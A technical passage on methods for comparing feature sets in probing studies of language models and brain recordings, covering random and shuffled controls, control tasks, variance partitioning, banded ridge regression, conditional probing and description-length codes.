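A researcher can measure the effect of a feature set's size alone instead of shrinking the set. They replace the features with random numbers in a table of the same shape, fit the same probe with the same tuning, and repeat this with many random draws. The real set's lead over the random ones is the part of its score that size doesn't explain.

The result of a random control depends on how the random numbers are assigned to the inputs. If every token gets new numbers, the control measures only how much the probe fits noise, which held-out data already show. If each word keeps the same random vector wherever it occurs, the vectors carry information about which word it is. With *k* random columns and *V* equally frequent words, a linear probe explains on average *k*/(*V* − 1) of the variance between words. For 100 columns and 10,000 words that is about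 1% (more in real text, where a few words make up a large share of the tokens). Trained 100-dimensional word vectors, such as the lexical features of Shen and colleagues, should explain much more of this variance if the network treats similar words similarly.

Cheng and colleagues used random features to test whether high dimension explains why some language-model layers predict the brain well. They gave each word in their podcasts a random input vector and computed sets of 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 random Fourier features from it. Each feature takes a random weighted sum of the vector's entries and passes it through a wave function. They used a ridge probe to predict fMRI responses from each set, as they did from the models' layers.

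The random features always predicted better as their intrinsic dimension rose, but the gains were small. The average correlation levelled off near 0.04 beyond an intrinsic dimension of about 150. Layers of language and speech models with lower intrinsic dimension had correlations above 0.1. Electrode recordings from the surface of the brain gave similar results.

The experiment rules out the idea that any feature set of high enough dimension would predict as well as these layers. Cheng and colleagues conclude that high intrinsic dimension is "necessary but not sufficient" for good prediction. The random features support the claim that it isn't sufficient but can't test whether it is necessary, and another of their experiments makes that less certain. When they fine-tuned a speech model to match the representations of the language model Llama-3-8B, the speech model's prediction of brain responses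 and its semantic content improved, but its intrinsic dimension did not rise.

The experiment also doesn't show which information in the layers explains their advantage over the random features. Cheng and colleagues attribute the advantage to abstract meaning, but random vectors carry at most which word was spoken and when, not its similarity to other words, its context or its spelling. Any feature set with useful information about the text might therefore beat them, whether or not that information is abstract. A more demanding control would be a high-dimensional set with shallow information about the text, such as fixed word vectors or letter sequences.

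### Shuffled features

Shuffling randomly reassigns the real feature vectors among the inputs. The researcher refits the probe, scores it, and repeats the process many times. The shuffled set has the same columns, distribution of values and correlations between columns as the original, so it also has the same effective dimensionality. It differs only in which input each feature vector is paired with.

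Researchers generally use the shuffled scores to test significance. *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (2026), for example, compares each voxel's score with 1,000 scores from shuffled data. This shows whether a feature set predicts a voxel better than chance, which letters and syntactic labels could both do easily. It doesn't make two sets comparable, because on held-out data a shuffled set scores around zero or below whether it has 10 columns or 300. Subtracting that score therefore doesn't remove the richer set's information advantage.

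Shuffling single tokens can also make the test too easy. Neighbouring words in a text resemble each other, as do neighbouring moments in a brain recording, and shuffling destroys this structure along with the link to the inputs. One solution is to shuffle larger units. *Refit the Probe* (2026) swaps labels between whole sequences, keeping each set of labels in its original order. In its three tasks, the control probes averaged about 50%, 24% and 18%, which is what a probe could achieve from a token's position alone. The real probes scored between 94% and 100%.

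Another solution is to shuffle labels only within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run leads to a correct answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The study therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 probes at the layers it focuses on outperform this control. Encoding probes could similarly be compared with a control that shuffles word classes among occurrences of the same word. The shuffled set would keep all the information about word identity and lose only what the class adds in context.

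### Control tasks

The best-known random control in language-model probing uses random labels instead of random features, because its designers were working with decoding probes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to know whether a probe's accuracy came from the activations or from the probe's own ability to learn. For a word-class probe, their control task works as follows:

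1. Give each distinct word in the corpus one of the 45 word classes at random, in proportion to how often each class occurs.
2. Label every occurrence of the word with that class, whatever its context. *Cat* might be a preposition throughout.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict these labels.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real classes. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

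The random labels have no linguistic pattern, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. The table shows results for ELMo in percent. The untrained network in the last row receives ELMo's trained word vectors as input.

| Probe and activations | Real classes | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
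| Linear, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The neural network was 0.1 points more accurate on the real task, but over 20 points better at memorising arbitrary labels. Hewitt and Liang reduced its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, which raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most common way to restrain such probes, didn't reliably help.

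A control can change how the two layers compare. Layer 1 has slightly higher accuracy, as earlier studies had also found, but layer 2 has higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify the word more easily from layer 1, and that knowing the word helps it guess the word's class.

These comparisons all use the same labels. Selectivity is harder to use for comparing feature sets, because each set needs its own control task and the tasks differ in difficulty. For parse links, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. With their simplest probe, selectivity was 6.6 for parse links and 26.0 for word classes. The gap doesn't show that ELMo represents word classes better, since the two control tasks have little in common.

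### How control tasks have fared

Control tasks are still standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents them as the way to tell whether a high score reflects the activations or the probe's capacity. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) follows the same steps to build one for word classes.

Random controls also catch real errors. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), probes for an object's colour had the right answer among their top ten guesses more than 88% of the time in all six models. Probes trained on the control labels did equally well. The task has only about eight possible colours, so a probe could score highly just by learning which answers occur. Without the control, the study would have reported a false positive for each model.

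Other results are harder to interpret. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity for the length of a word's parse link and for its depth in the parse tree, at every stage of training. Both depend on the sentence, but the control labels depend only on the word, which a linear probe can easily read from the activations, so the control task was easier than the real one. For tasks based on word sequences, the control probe couldn't handle words it hadn't seen. Selectivity was higher than the real probe's own score, which can happen only if the control scored below zero, so this selectivity partly measures how badly the control failed.

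Sometimes the control doesn't suit the task. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses probes to study how language models count the letters in a word. The correct answer depends only on the word, as it does in a control task, so the paper argues that control tasks don't apply. It instead tests its probes on words that were absent from the fitting data, where memorising a list of words wouldn't help.

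Selectivity measures a mixture of the probe's capacity and how easily the probe can identify words in the activations. Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe could learn a control task, since the labels are random, which implies that control accuracy shouldn't depend on the activations. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially on a model with random weights for all three probing methods it compared. Control accuracy also varied in Hewitt and Liang's own results, where the same linear probe scored 65.2 and 71.2 on two layers of ELMo.

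Pimentel and colleagues object that a control task is trivial, because the ideal solution is a lookup table that returns the label a word had in the fitting data and guesses the most common label for new words. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore favours probes that memorise poorly, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. The real task also includes ambiguity, since *love* can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives the word the same label everywhere.

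Their alternative is a control function, which removes some information from the activations in a known way, for example by replacing a word's activation with a vector that depends only on the word. The gain is the information about the label that the original activation carries beyond this reduced version, the term $I(T;R \mid c(R))$ in the earlier equation for decoding probes.

The fastText vectors and word indices in the earlier table of word classes were two such controls. For parse relations in English, BERT gained 0.55 bits out of 4.48 over fastText, or about 12%, the highest of the eleven languages. For encoding probes, a researcher can similarly compare syntactic labels in context with a version that always gives each word its most common label. The difference in score comes from the context.

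### A procedure for a fair comparison

Two feature sets should be compared at several sizes, because a result at one size can be an artifact of the chosen cutoff. The following steps apply to encoding probes.

1. Choose the coding of both sets, the class of probe and the data split before fitting anything. Keep whole passages together in the split. If either set can identify individual words, also reserve some words for the held-out data.
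2. Score both full sets with several amounts of fitting data, to check that the curves have levelled off.
3. Cut both sets to a series of sizes, such as 5, 10, 20 and 40 columns, up to the full size of the smaller set, and continue the curve of the larger set beyond that point. Find the components or select the features on the fitting data alone, and use at least two methods of cutting, since PCA can discard what matters.
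4. At each size, fit random features tied to the inputs in the same way as the real ones, for example one random vector per word for a set of word features. Repeat this with many random draws, and report each set's lead over its control along with its raw score.
5. Test significance with shuffles that preserve the order within a text or recording.
6. Publish the whole set of curves. If one set leads at every size, with every method of cutting, and also has the larger lead over its control, size is unlikely to explain the ranking. If the curves cross, report where they cross instead of naming a winner.

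## Fitting two feature sets together

Even when two feature sets are matched by size, scoring each one separately can't show how much they overlap in what they predict. Word classes and word vectors might predict the same part of a network's activations or quite different parts, and each set could get the same score in either case. Researchers can tell these cases apart by fitting a third probe on both sets at once.

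### Variance partitioning

The third probe gets the columns of both sets side by side. Its score is R²(A, B). The unique variance of set A is what this joint probe loses when a researcher removes A, and the unique variance of B works the same way. The rest of the joint score is the shared part:

$$U_A = R^2(A,B) - R^2(B), \qquad U_B = R^2(A,B) - R^2(A)$$

$$S = R^2(A) + R^2(B) - R^2(A,B)$$

If A scores 0.30 alone, B scores 0.45 alone, and the two score 0.50 together, then 0.05 is unique to A, 0.20 is unique to B, and 0.25 is shared. B can account for 0.25 of the 0.30 that A explains, so a researcher who fitted only A would greatly overestimate its contribution.

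Subtracting one unique part from the other gives

$$U_A - U_B = R^2(A) - R^2(B)$$

In the example, both sides are −0.15. With two sets, the one with the higher separate score always also has the higher unique variance, so variance partitioning can't correct a ranking that complexity has distorted.

### Negative parts

The shared part is a difference between scores, so it can fall below zero. This happens when the two sets together explain more than the sum of what each explains alone.

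Suppose a unit in a speech model tracks the loudness of the speaker's voice. Set A contains the loudness of the recording, which is the voice plus background noise, and set B contains only the noise. If voice and noise are independent and have equal variance, A explains half of the unit's variance and B explains none of it. A linear probe with both sets can subtract the noise from the recording and explain all of the variance. The shared variance is then 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5, and B has a unique variance of 0.5 although it predicts nothing by itself, an effect statisticians call suppression.

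Negative parts also appear in published results. *Representational structure of perceived food attributes in human occipitotemporal cortex* marks them with hatching and relies mainly on unique variance, because the sign of a shared part is hard to interpret when predictors are strongly correlated. But suppression affects unique variance too. *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* states that its method probably overestimates the unique variance of the models it compares with its own, although those estimates were already very small.

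Noise can also produce negative values. Suppose a researcher takes 10 features with a best achievable R² of 0.30, adds 300 irrelevant ones, and fits each set and their combination by least squares on 1,000 tokens. By the earlier formula, the expected held-out R² is about 0.29 for the 10 features, −0.43 for the 300 and −0.01 for all 310. The unique variance of the irrelevant features is therefore about −0.3.

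Some studies, including *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*, replace negative scores with zero. In this example, that would make the shared part 0 + 0.29 − 0 = 0.29, as if the irrelevant features explained everything the useful ones do. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026) uses squared correlations instead of R² to partition the brain activity that LLaMA2-7B and SCRIBE's word ratings predict. Squared correlations are never negative, even when the predictions are worse than always guessing the average.

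### What a joint fit can establish

A joint fit is most useful for showing that a small feature set adds something. If word classes improve the held-out score of a probe that already has word vectors, they give the probe something it couldn't get from the vectors. Shen and colleagues used this reasoning to test whether syntax is decodable from activations only because particular words tend to have particular classes. They found that removing the syntactic features from the joint probe made its predictions worse for BERT and two versions of wav2vec2, even though the lexical vectors remained.

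This shows that the lexical vectors don't account for everything the syntactic features explain. It is weaker evidence that the models encode syntax. A linear classifier on the vectors identified the word class correctly for only 63% of tokens, so the syntactic set may partly supply information about individual words that the vectors leave out. The set also includes word position and sentence length, which a network can represent without representing syntax.

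A large set still gains unique variance from its size. In the earlier calculation, 100 columns of random values, fixed for each word, explained about 1% of the variance between 10,000 equally frequent words. If a researcher added these columns to a handful of syntactic labels, nearly all of that 1% would count as unique variance and would remain on held-out data.

Shen and colleagues tested the effect of size by reducing the lexical vectors with PCA before fitting the joint probe to wav2vec2. With 25 of the 100 dimensions, the size of their acoustic set, the vectors kept about 57% of their unique variance, and with 10 they kept about 29%. Shen and colleagues conclude that much of the lexical contribution reflects dimensionality. But the reduction also discards lexical information, so the drop can't be attributed to dimensionality alone. They also shuffled a feature set instead of removing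 it, which keeps the number of columns constant, and the results hardly changed. This agrees with the earlier calculation that the number of weights hardly matters with so many tokens.

Shen and colleagues put more trust in comparing one feature set across several models, where the set's size is constant. For example, they trained a version of wav2vec2 to identify speakers. In its top layers, the joint probe explained most of the variance with the speaker labels and almost none without them. In the original model, removing the speaker labels made much less difference.

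*Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) argues that the number of features in a set doesn't predict its unique variance on its own. The paper predicted brain activity from features of the language model GPT-2 XL, extracted with a sparse autoencoder (a network that splits activations into many features, few of them active at once). At layer 24, the joint R² was 0.092, and the unique variance was 0.048 for the semantic features and 0.000 for the lexical features. However, the paper describes the lexical group as the second largest at early layers, and layer 24 is halfway through the network, so the lexical group may not have been large there.

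### When one set determines the other

Suppose A is a function of B. Inputs with the same value of B then have the same value of A, so grouping inputs by both feature sets gives the same groups as grouping them by B alone. An unbounded probe predicts each group's average activation, so R²(A, B) equals R²(B), and A's unique variance is zero in every network. The shared variance is R²(A), and B's unique variance is R²(B) − R²(A), the gap from the earlier proof. The joint fit therefore gives no information beyond the two separate scores.

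A can have a large unique variance when the probe is restricted. The table uses the earlier unit, whose activations are 1, 3, 6 and 10, and the codes 3, 1, 4 and 2. Each code belongs to one word, so the codes determine the word class.

| Probe | Codes alone | Class alone | Both | Unique to codes | Unique to class | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.98 | −0.20 |
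| Unbounded | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.78 |

With the linear probe, word class has a unique variance of 0.98, even though it contains no information that the codes lack. A positive unique variance can therefore mean that a set has new information, or only that it has information already in the other set, in a form the probe can use. A study that adds syntactic labels to a linear probe on the letters of a sentence would have the same problem.

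### Conditional probing

Hewitt and colleagues apply the same idea to decoding probes. Researchers often compare a probe on a layer's activations with a probe on a simple baseline, such as word vectors that ignore context. If a layer stored word class only for ambiguous words such as *walk*, its probe would do worse than the one on the word vectors, because most words are unambiguous. A researcher would conclude that the layer contains less information about word class than the baseline, even though it contains exactly the information the baseline lacks.

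Conditional probing avoids this by training one probe on the baseline B together with the activation R, and another on B with zeros in place of the activation. The difference between their scores estimates the usable information about the label T that R adds to B:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to T\mid B) = H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid B,R)$$

As before, H is the lowest average penalty that the class of probes allows. In the encoding direction, with the linear Gaussian probes from the discussion of usable information, the same formula gives the unique variance of A times the total variance of the activations, so unique variance is a special case of conditional probing.

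Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes to predict five properties of English text from ELMo and RoBERTa (a successor to BERT). The baseline was each model's input layer, which gives a word the same vector in every context. The table shows the results in bits for ELMo's two contextual layers.

| Property | Layer 1 minus baseline | Layer 2 minus baseline | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
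|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word class (17 labels) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Fine-grained word class | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Parse relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entity | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

When the layers are probed separately, layer 1 has 0.04 bits more information about word class than layer 2. Including the baseline reduces the difference to 0.02 bits, or 0.01 for the fine-grained classes. Much of what layer 2 lacked was therefore information about the word itself, which the baseline supplies. This fits Hewitt and Liang's suggestion that a probe can identify the word more easily from layer 1 than from layer 2.

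In RoBERTa, the separate scores suggested that information about word class fades in the later layers. The conditional scores showed that only the part already available in the input layer fades, while the part from context persists much deeper. Conditioning made no difference to the results for named entities and sentiment.

In theory, a conditional score can't be lower than the corresponding difference from the baseline, because a probe that has both inputs can ignore the baseline. The drop from 0.18 to 0.17 for sentiment must therefore come from errors in the estimates. Differences of 0.01 bits elsewhere in the table may be just as unreliable.

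*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses the baseline as a floor for probing scores. The choice of floor depends on the scientific question, so it isn't always a layer of the model. The paper also adds a ceiling, which is how well the full input predicts the property.

### One penalty or several

Joint probes often need a ridge penalty, but using a single penalty for both feature sets introduces a bias. Ridge regression makes the same predictions as a Bayesian model with the same zero-centred normal prior on every weight. If all features are uncorrelated and have the same variance, a set of 300 features is expected under this prior to contribute 30 times as much variance as a set of 10. Ridge regression also relies more on features with large values, so a shared penalty favours sets with many features or large values, especially when data is scarce.

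Banded ridge regression gives each set its own penalty. For a unit with activations *x* and feature tables A and B, it minimises

$$\lVert x - A w_A - B w_B \rVert^2 + \lambda_A \lVert w_A \rVert^2 + \lambda_B \lVert w_B \rVert^2$$

Researchers choose the penalties as in ordinary ridge regression, except that they have to try combinations of values. Dividing each feature set's columns by the square root of its penalty and then running ordinary ridge regression with a penalty of 1 gives the same predictions as banded ridge, so banded ridge in effect scales each feature set based on the data.

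The best penalties for two feature sets can differ greatly. Suppose all features are uncorrelated and have the same variance, and that 10 of them explain 0.30 of a unit's variance in equal parts while 300 others explain 0.20 in equal parts. Each feature then explains 0.03 in the small set and about 0.0007 in the large one. The best penalty is inversely proportional to the variance each feature explains, so the large set needs a penalty 45 times as strong. A single penalty for both sets shrinks the small set's useful weights too much, lets the large set fit noise, or does some of both. *Neural encoding of linguistic features during natural sentence reading* lists differences in units, sparsity and correlations among features as further reasons for separate penalties.

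Nunez-Elizalde, Huth and Gallant (2019) showed in *Voxelwise encoding models with non-spherical multivariate normal priors* that banded ridge substantially improves predictions of brain activity from combined feature sets. Their paper *Improving predictive models using non-spherical Gaussian priors* describes one such test. Three people watched hours of films during fMRI, and the joint probe had one set of features for motion and another for the objects and actions on screen. The probe predicted responses to new films poorly when both sets shared one penalty, and far better in most of the visual cortex when each set had its own.

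The same paper shows that a redundant set can also change a ridge probe's predictions. An earlier film study labelled objects such as dogs, then added broader categories such as "canine" and "carnivore". The broader labels are sums of the narrower ones, so they add no information. But under ridge regression they bias the probe toward similar weights for *dog* and *cat*. In the same way, word classes could explain unique variance beyond a full set of word columns by helping the probe generalise from limited data.

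In *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression*, Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues (2022) explain that giving each feature set its own penalty also selects among the sets, because a very strong penalty effectively removes a set. Motion and object categories are correlated in natural films, so a probe with only the categories predicts activity in early visual areas well enough that those areas seem to represent categories. The banded probe effectively removed the categories when predicting those areas.

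Their larger test used 22 feature sets to predict 85,483 voxels in one person who watched short films. Variance partitioning splits the score of *m* sets into 2ᵐ − 1 parts and needs a probe for each combination of sets, which for 22 sets means more than four million. They instead split the score of one joint probe. If *xᵢ* is the measured response with its average subtracted, *x̂ᵢ* the prediction and *x̂ᵢⱼ* the part of the prediction that comes from set *j*, that set's share is

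$$\tilde R_j^2 = \frac{\sum_i \hat x_{ij}\,(2x_i - \hat x_i)}{\sum_i x_i^2}$$

The feature sets' shares add up to the joint R². Dupré la Tour and colleagues used these shares to calculate the effective number of sets in use, which equals *k* when *k* sets contribute equally. For most of the well-predicted voxels, this number was between 2.4 and 10.3 with one penalty for all sets and between 1.0 and 3.7 with a separate penalty for each set. The probes with separate penalties also predicted better.

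A set can be related to the response and still have a share near zero, because the probe may have dropped it in favour of a similar set. If two sets are identical, the choice between them can depend on details such as where the search for penalties starts. Banded ridge, like ordinary ridge regression, doesn't remove the advantage a richer set has from containing more information.

*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) applied banded ridge to fMRI from 49 English speakers who listened to *The Little Prince*. It compared the context-free input layer of a multilingual BERT with its last layer. The last layer explained significant unique variance in 46 of 416 brain regions, and the input layer did in none. But in separate fits, fastText vectors, which also ignore context, predicted brain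 activity at least as well as the last layer did. The last layer's unique variance is measured against BERT's own input layer, so it doesn't show that context gives an advantage over every context-free feature set.

### Variance and importance

Researchers often treat unique variance as a measure of how much a feature set matters to the network. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this assumption in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, using networks whose tasks they had designed.

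In the main experiment, a small four-layer network received 32 binary inputs and had to compute two outputs. The easy output was the value of one input. The hard output was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. The remaining 27 inputs were noise. The network got both outputs right on every held-out input. Once computed, each feature had the same role of determining one output.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (*Representation biases*, 2025) then fitted linear encoding probes to the layer just before the outputs. According to the paper's figures, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. Because the two features were statistically independent, they shared no explained variance, so these percentages are also their unique variances.

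To check that the network used both features, they shifted the activations along the direction the probe had found for each one. Shifts along the easy feature's direction changed the easy answer on every test input and left the hard answer alone. Shifts along the hard feature's direction changed only the hard answer, unless they were extremely large. The hard answer flipped after smaller shifts than the easy answer did, as one would expect if the hard feature takes up less variance.

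Lampinen and colleagues found two causes for the gap. The network learns the easy feature first, and features learned earlier tend to take up more variance. Training on the hard task first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The network can also compute the hard feature through many different intermediate steps, which a probe given only the final yes-or-no answer can't capture. When the researchers gave the probe a separate label for every pattern of the relevant inputs, the gap disappeared for networks that had learned the hard task first, but remained large for networks that had learned both together. Labels for all 16 patterns can also capture more than a single yes-or-no feature, so their number may account for part of the improvement.

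Other properties had similar effects. Features present in only 10% of the training examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. In transformers that labelled sentences, the identity of the main noun explained much more variance near the output than whether the noun was singular or plural, probably because identity has more possible values.

Networks don't always favour the easier feature. In one set of image networks, those with residual connections (which carry a layer's input past the layer) represented shape more strongly than colour, although shape was harder to learn. The small networks ended up slightly favouring the hard feature when trained with Adam, a common training method, and moderate dropout.

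Comparisons of feature sets therefore face two biases that can work in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel. The probe favours richer sets, and the network usually gives more variance to simpler features. For example, word class might explain more of a layer's variance than parse-tree depth because the network learned word class earlier, even if the network's outputs depend equally on both.

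Variance can still matter for what a network does later. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the small network's activations to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. Lampinen and colleagues accept that the differences in variance are real properties of the network, but call them biases because they distort researchers' conclusions about what the network computes. They also doubt that ignoring variance would help, because all but two dimensions of the small network's last layer are irrelevant to its outputs, and a measure that weighted every dimension equally would mostly measure noise.

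Interventions such as the shifts described above can confirm that a network uses a feature. But researchers usually choose what to intervene on with methods that depend on variance, such as regression or PCA, so they may never test a feature that explains little variance. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the first two principal components of the small network's activations, the network still got the easy answer right every time, but its accuracy on the hard one was at chance.

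## Charging feature sets for their description length

Neither matching feature sets by size nor fitting them together gives a rule for weighing how well a set predicts against how large it is. Information theory provides one by measuring both in bits. Suppose a sender has to transmit a network's activations to a receiver who already knows the feature values for every token. The sender can describe a probe and then send only the probe's errors. The description length is the total number of bits, including those for the probe, and a good feature set makes it short.

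### The two-part code

An ideal code spends −log₂ *p* bits on an event of probability *p*. Suppose a probe's errors on one unit are Gaussian with variance *s*², and the sender rounds activations to steps of size δ. Each token then costs about ½ log₂(2πe*s*²) − log₂ δ bits. Without features, *s*² is the variance of the activations. With features it is 1 − R² times that, so over *n* tokens the features save

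$$\frac{n}{2}\log_2\frac{1}{1-R^2}$$

The rounding step cancels in the subtraction.

The sender must also transmit the probe's weights. Noise leaves each weight uncertain by an amount proportional to 1/√*n*, and extra precision beyond that doesn't noticeably improve the predictions. The number of values worth distinguishing therefore grows as √*n*, and specifying one takes ½ log₂ *n* bits plus a constant. For *p* weights, this adds about (*p*/2) log₂ *n* bits to the message.

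The two-part length is half the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), converted from natural logarithms to bits. The BIC, which Gideon Schwarz proposed in 1978, is *p* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*, where *L* is the probability that the fitted model gives to the data. Hirotugu Akaike's older criterion (AIC, 1974) is 2*p* − 2 ln *L*. When it is halved and converted in the same way, its penalty is about 1.44 bits per weight, however much data there is. Lower values are better for both.

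Suppose that a set of 20 features reaches an R² of 0.30 on the transmitted tokens, that a set of 2,000 reaches 0.45, and that each set's score is the same at both sample sizes.

| Tokens | Features | Bits saved on activations | Bits for the weights | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 2,570 | 130 | 2,440 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 4,310 | 13,290 | −8,980 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 257,300 | 200 | 257,100 |
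| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 431,200 | 19,900 | 411,300 |

At 10,000 tokens, the sender would do better with no probe than with one that uses the large feature set. At a million tokens, the large set is clearly the best choice. It becomes better than the small set at about 94,000 tokens, or at about 16,400 under the AIC's fixed penalty.

### Why the charge fades

The large probe's weights take 1.3 bits per token to describe at 10,000 tokens and 0.02 bits at a million, while the saving per token stays at 0.43 bits. With enough data, any advantage in R² outweighs any fixed number of weights. Raising R² from 0.30 to 0.31 offsets 1,600 extra weights after about 1.6 million tokens, which is a small corpus for language modelling.

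A penalty on the probe therefore doesn't solve the problem in Ivanova and colleagues' letters example. It corrects for the number of weights, but the letters' advantage in information grows in proportion to the amount of data.

A very flexible probe doesn't change this conclusion. A lookup table with an entry for every sentence does need a long description, because it grows with the corpus. But a copy of the network is a probe of fixed size that computes the activations from the letters. The smallest GPT-2 model has about 124 million weights, or 2 billion bits at 16 bits each. One of its layers has 768 units, which take 5,376 bits per token at 7 bits per unit. After about 370,000 tokens, describing the whole network would therefore take fewer bits than describing the layer's activations directly, and the letters would predict the layer perfectly with almost no additional bits per token.

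### Charging for the features

So far the receiver has had the features for free. If the sender has to transmit them too, at an average of *c* bits per input, the total for a feature set is

$$L(\text{weights}) + n\,c + L(\text{activations}\mid\text{features, weights})$$

The charge *nc* grows as fast as the saving, so it doesn't fade.

Word identity and word class tied with perfect scores on the earlier unit, whose activations were 2, 2, 8 and 8 for *cat*, *dog*, *run* and *eat*. If the words are equally frequent, naming the word takes 2 bits and naming the class takes 1, so a score that includes description length favors word class by one bit per token at any sample size.

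A feature set's description length can differ a lot from its number of features. *ISBC* (2026) describes news articles by short lists of yes/no features that it learns from a Qwen model's text embeddings. The description length was 11.32 bits per article with 16 features and 14.20 bits with 32. Doubling the number of features raised it by only about a quarter because some combinations of features are much more common than others.

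#### The choices it requires

The sender transmits each token's features once and uses them to encode every unit in the layer. Suppose a linear probe on word classes reaches an R² of 0.10 in each of 768 units, and one on letters reaches 0.12. If we treat the units as independent and ignore the bits needed to send the weights, the classes save 58 bits per token and the letters save 71. English word classes take about 3.6 bits per word to send, while five letters and a space take 28.5 bits if the code treats all 27 symbols as equally likely. Subtracting these bits leaves a net saving of 55 bits for the classes and 42 for the letters.

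A better code for English reverses this result. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English text carries roughly one bit per letter, which would shorten the code for the letters to about 6 bits per word and raise their net saving to 65 bits. The researcher has to choose a code for each feature set, and here that choice determines which set wins. The code for the units also matters, because real units are correlated. A code that exploits these correlations usually leaves fewer bits for the features to save, while the description length of the features stays the same.

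The precision of the recorded activations affects the comparison unless a probe's errors are much larger than the rounding step. A feature set that predicts a unit exactly saves 7 bits per token if the researcher records activations to 7 bits, and 16 bits if to 16. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) offer a way to choose the precision. They coarsened the activations of DINOv3, a vision model, until it got worse at its tasks. The right precision depends on the task, because performance on classification and segmentation hardly dropped until the coarsened activations kept only about 80% of the variance, while depth estimation needed 90% to retain 95% of its accuracy.

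#### The limit with ideal codes

If the sender may use any probe and any code, the charge stops being useful. Write H for the number of bits that an ideal code needs, A for the features and X for the rounded activations. Sending A and then X costs the same as sending X and then A:

$$H(A) + H(X\mid A) = H(X) + H(A\mid X)$$

H(X) is the same for every feature set, so the ranking depends only on H(A | X), the information that the features contain and the activations lack. In the four-word example, this is the one bit that separates *cat* from *dog*, which the unit doesn't encode. But a whole layer of a language model generally determines the text it has read, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved. If the activations are rounded finely enough, H(A | X) is then zero for any features computed from that text, so letters, syntactic labels and no features at all have the same total. A charge in bits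 per input can separate feature sets only if the researcher also restricts the probe or the code for the activations.

### Online codes and learning curves

The two-part code requires the sender and receiver to agree on how to describe the probe's weights, which is awkward for a neural network. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) introduced the language-model probing literature to two codes that avoid this problem. Its probes decode labels from activations, so the sender transmits the labels and the receiver already has the activations.

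In the online code, sender and receiver agree only on the probe's architecture, random seed and training procedure.

1. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels with a uniform code, at log₂ *K* bits each for *K* possible labels.
2. Both sides train the same probe on those labels.
3. The sender uses that probe to encode the labels up to 0.2% of the data, and both sides retrain on everything sent so far.
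4. They repeat this with blocks that roughly double in size, until the sender has transmitted all the labels.

The sender doesn't transmit the probe's weights, because the receiver can train an identical probe. The probe adds to the description length through the extra bits needed to encode early blocks, when it predicts badly. The total description length is closely related to the area under the learning curve, which plots a probe's performance against the amount of training data.

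For a linear encoding probe with Gaussian errors, the online code gives the same penalty as before. After *m* tokens, noise in the weights raises the held-out error by a fraction of about *p*/*m*, which adds about *p*/(2*m*) × log₂ e bits to the code length of the next token. Summed over *m* up to *n*, these bits grow as (*p*/2) log₂ *n*, so the online penalty per token also shrinks with more data.

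The other code, the variational code, describes each weight only as precisely as the labels require and removes neurons that take more bits to describe than they save. Voita and Titov tested both codes on the control task of Hewitt and Liang, in which each word has a random class. They used the same ELMo model and probes with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. The table shows the real word classes first and the control task second.

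| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Online code (kilobits) | Variational code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 |

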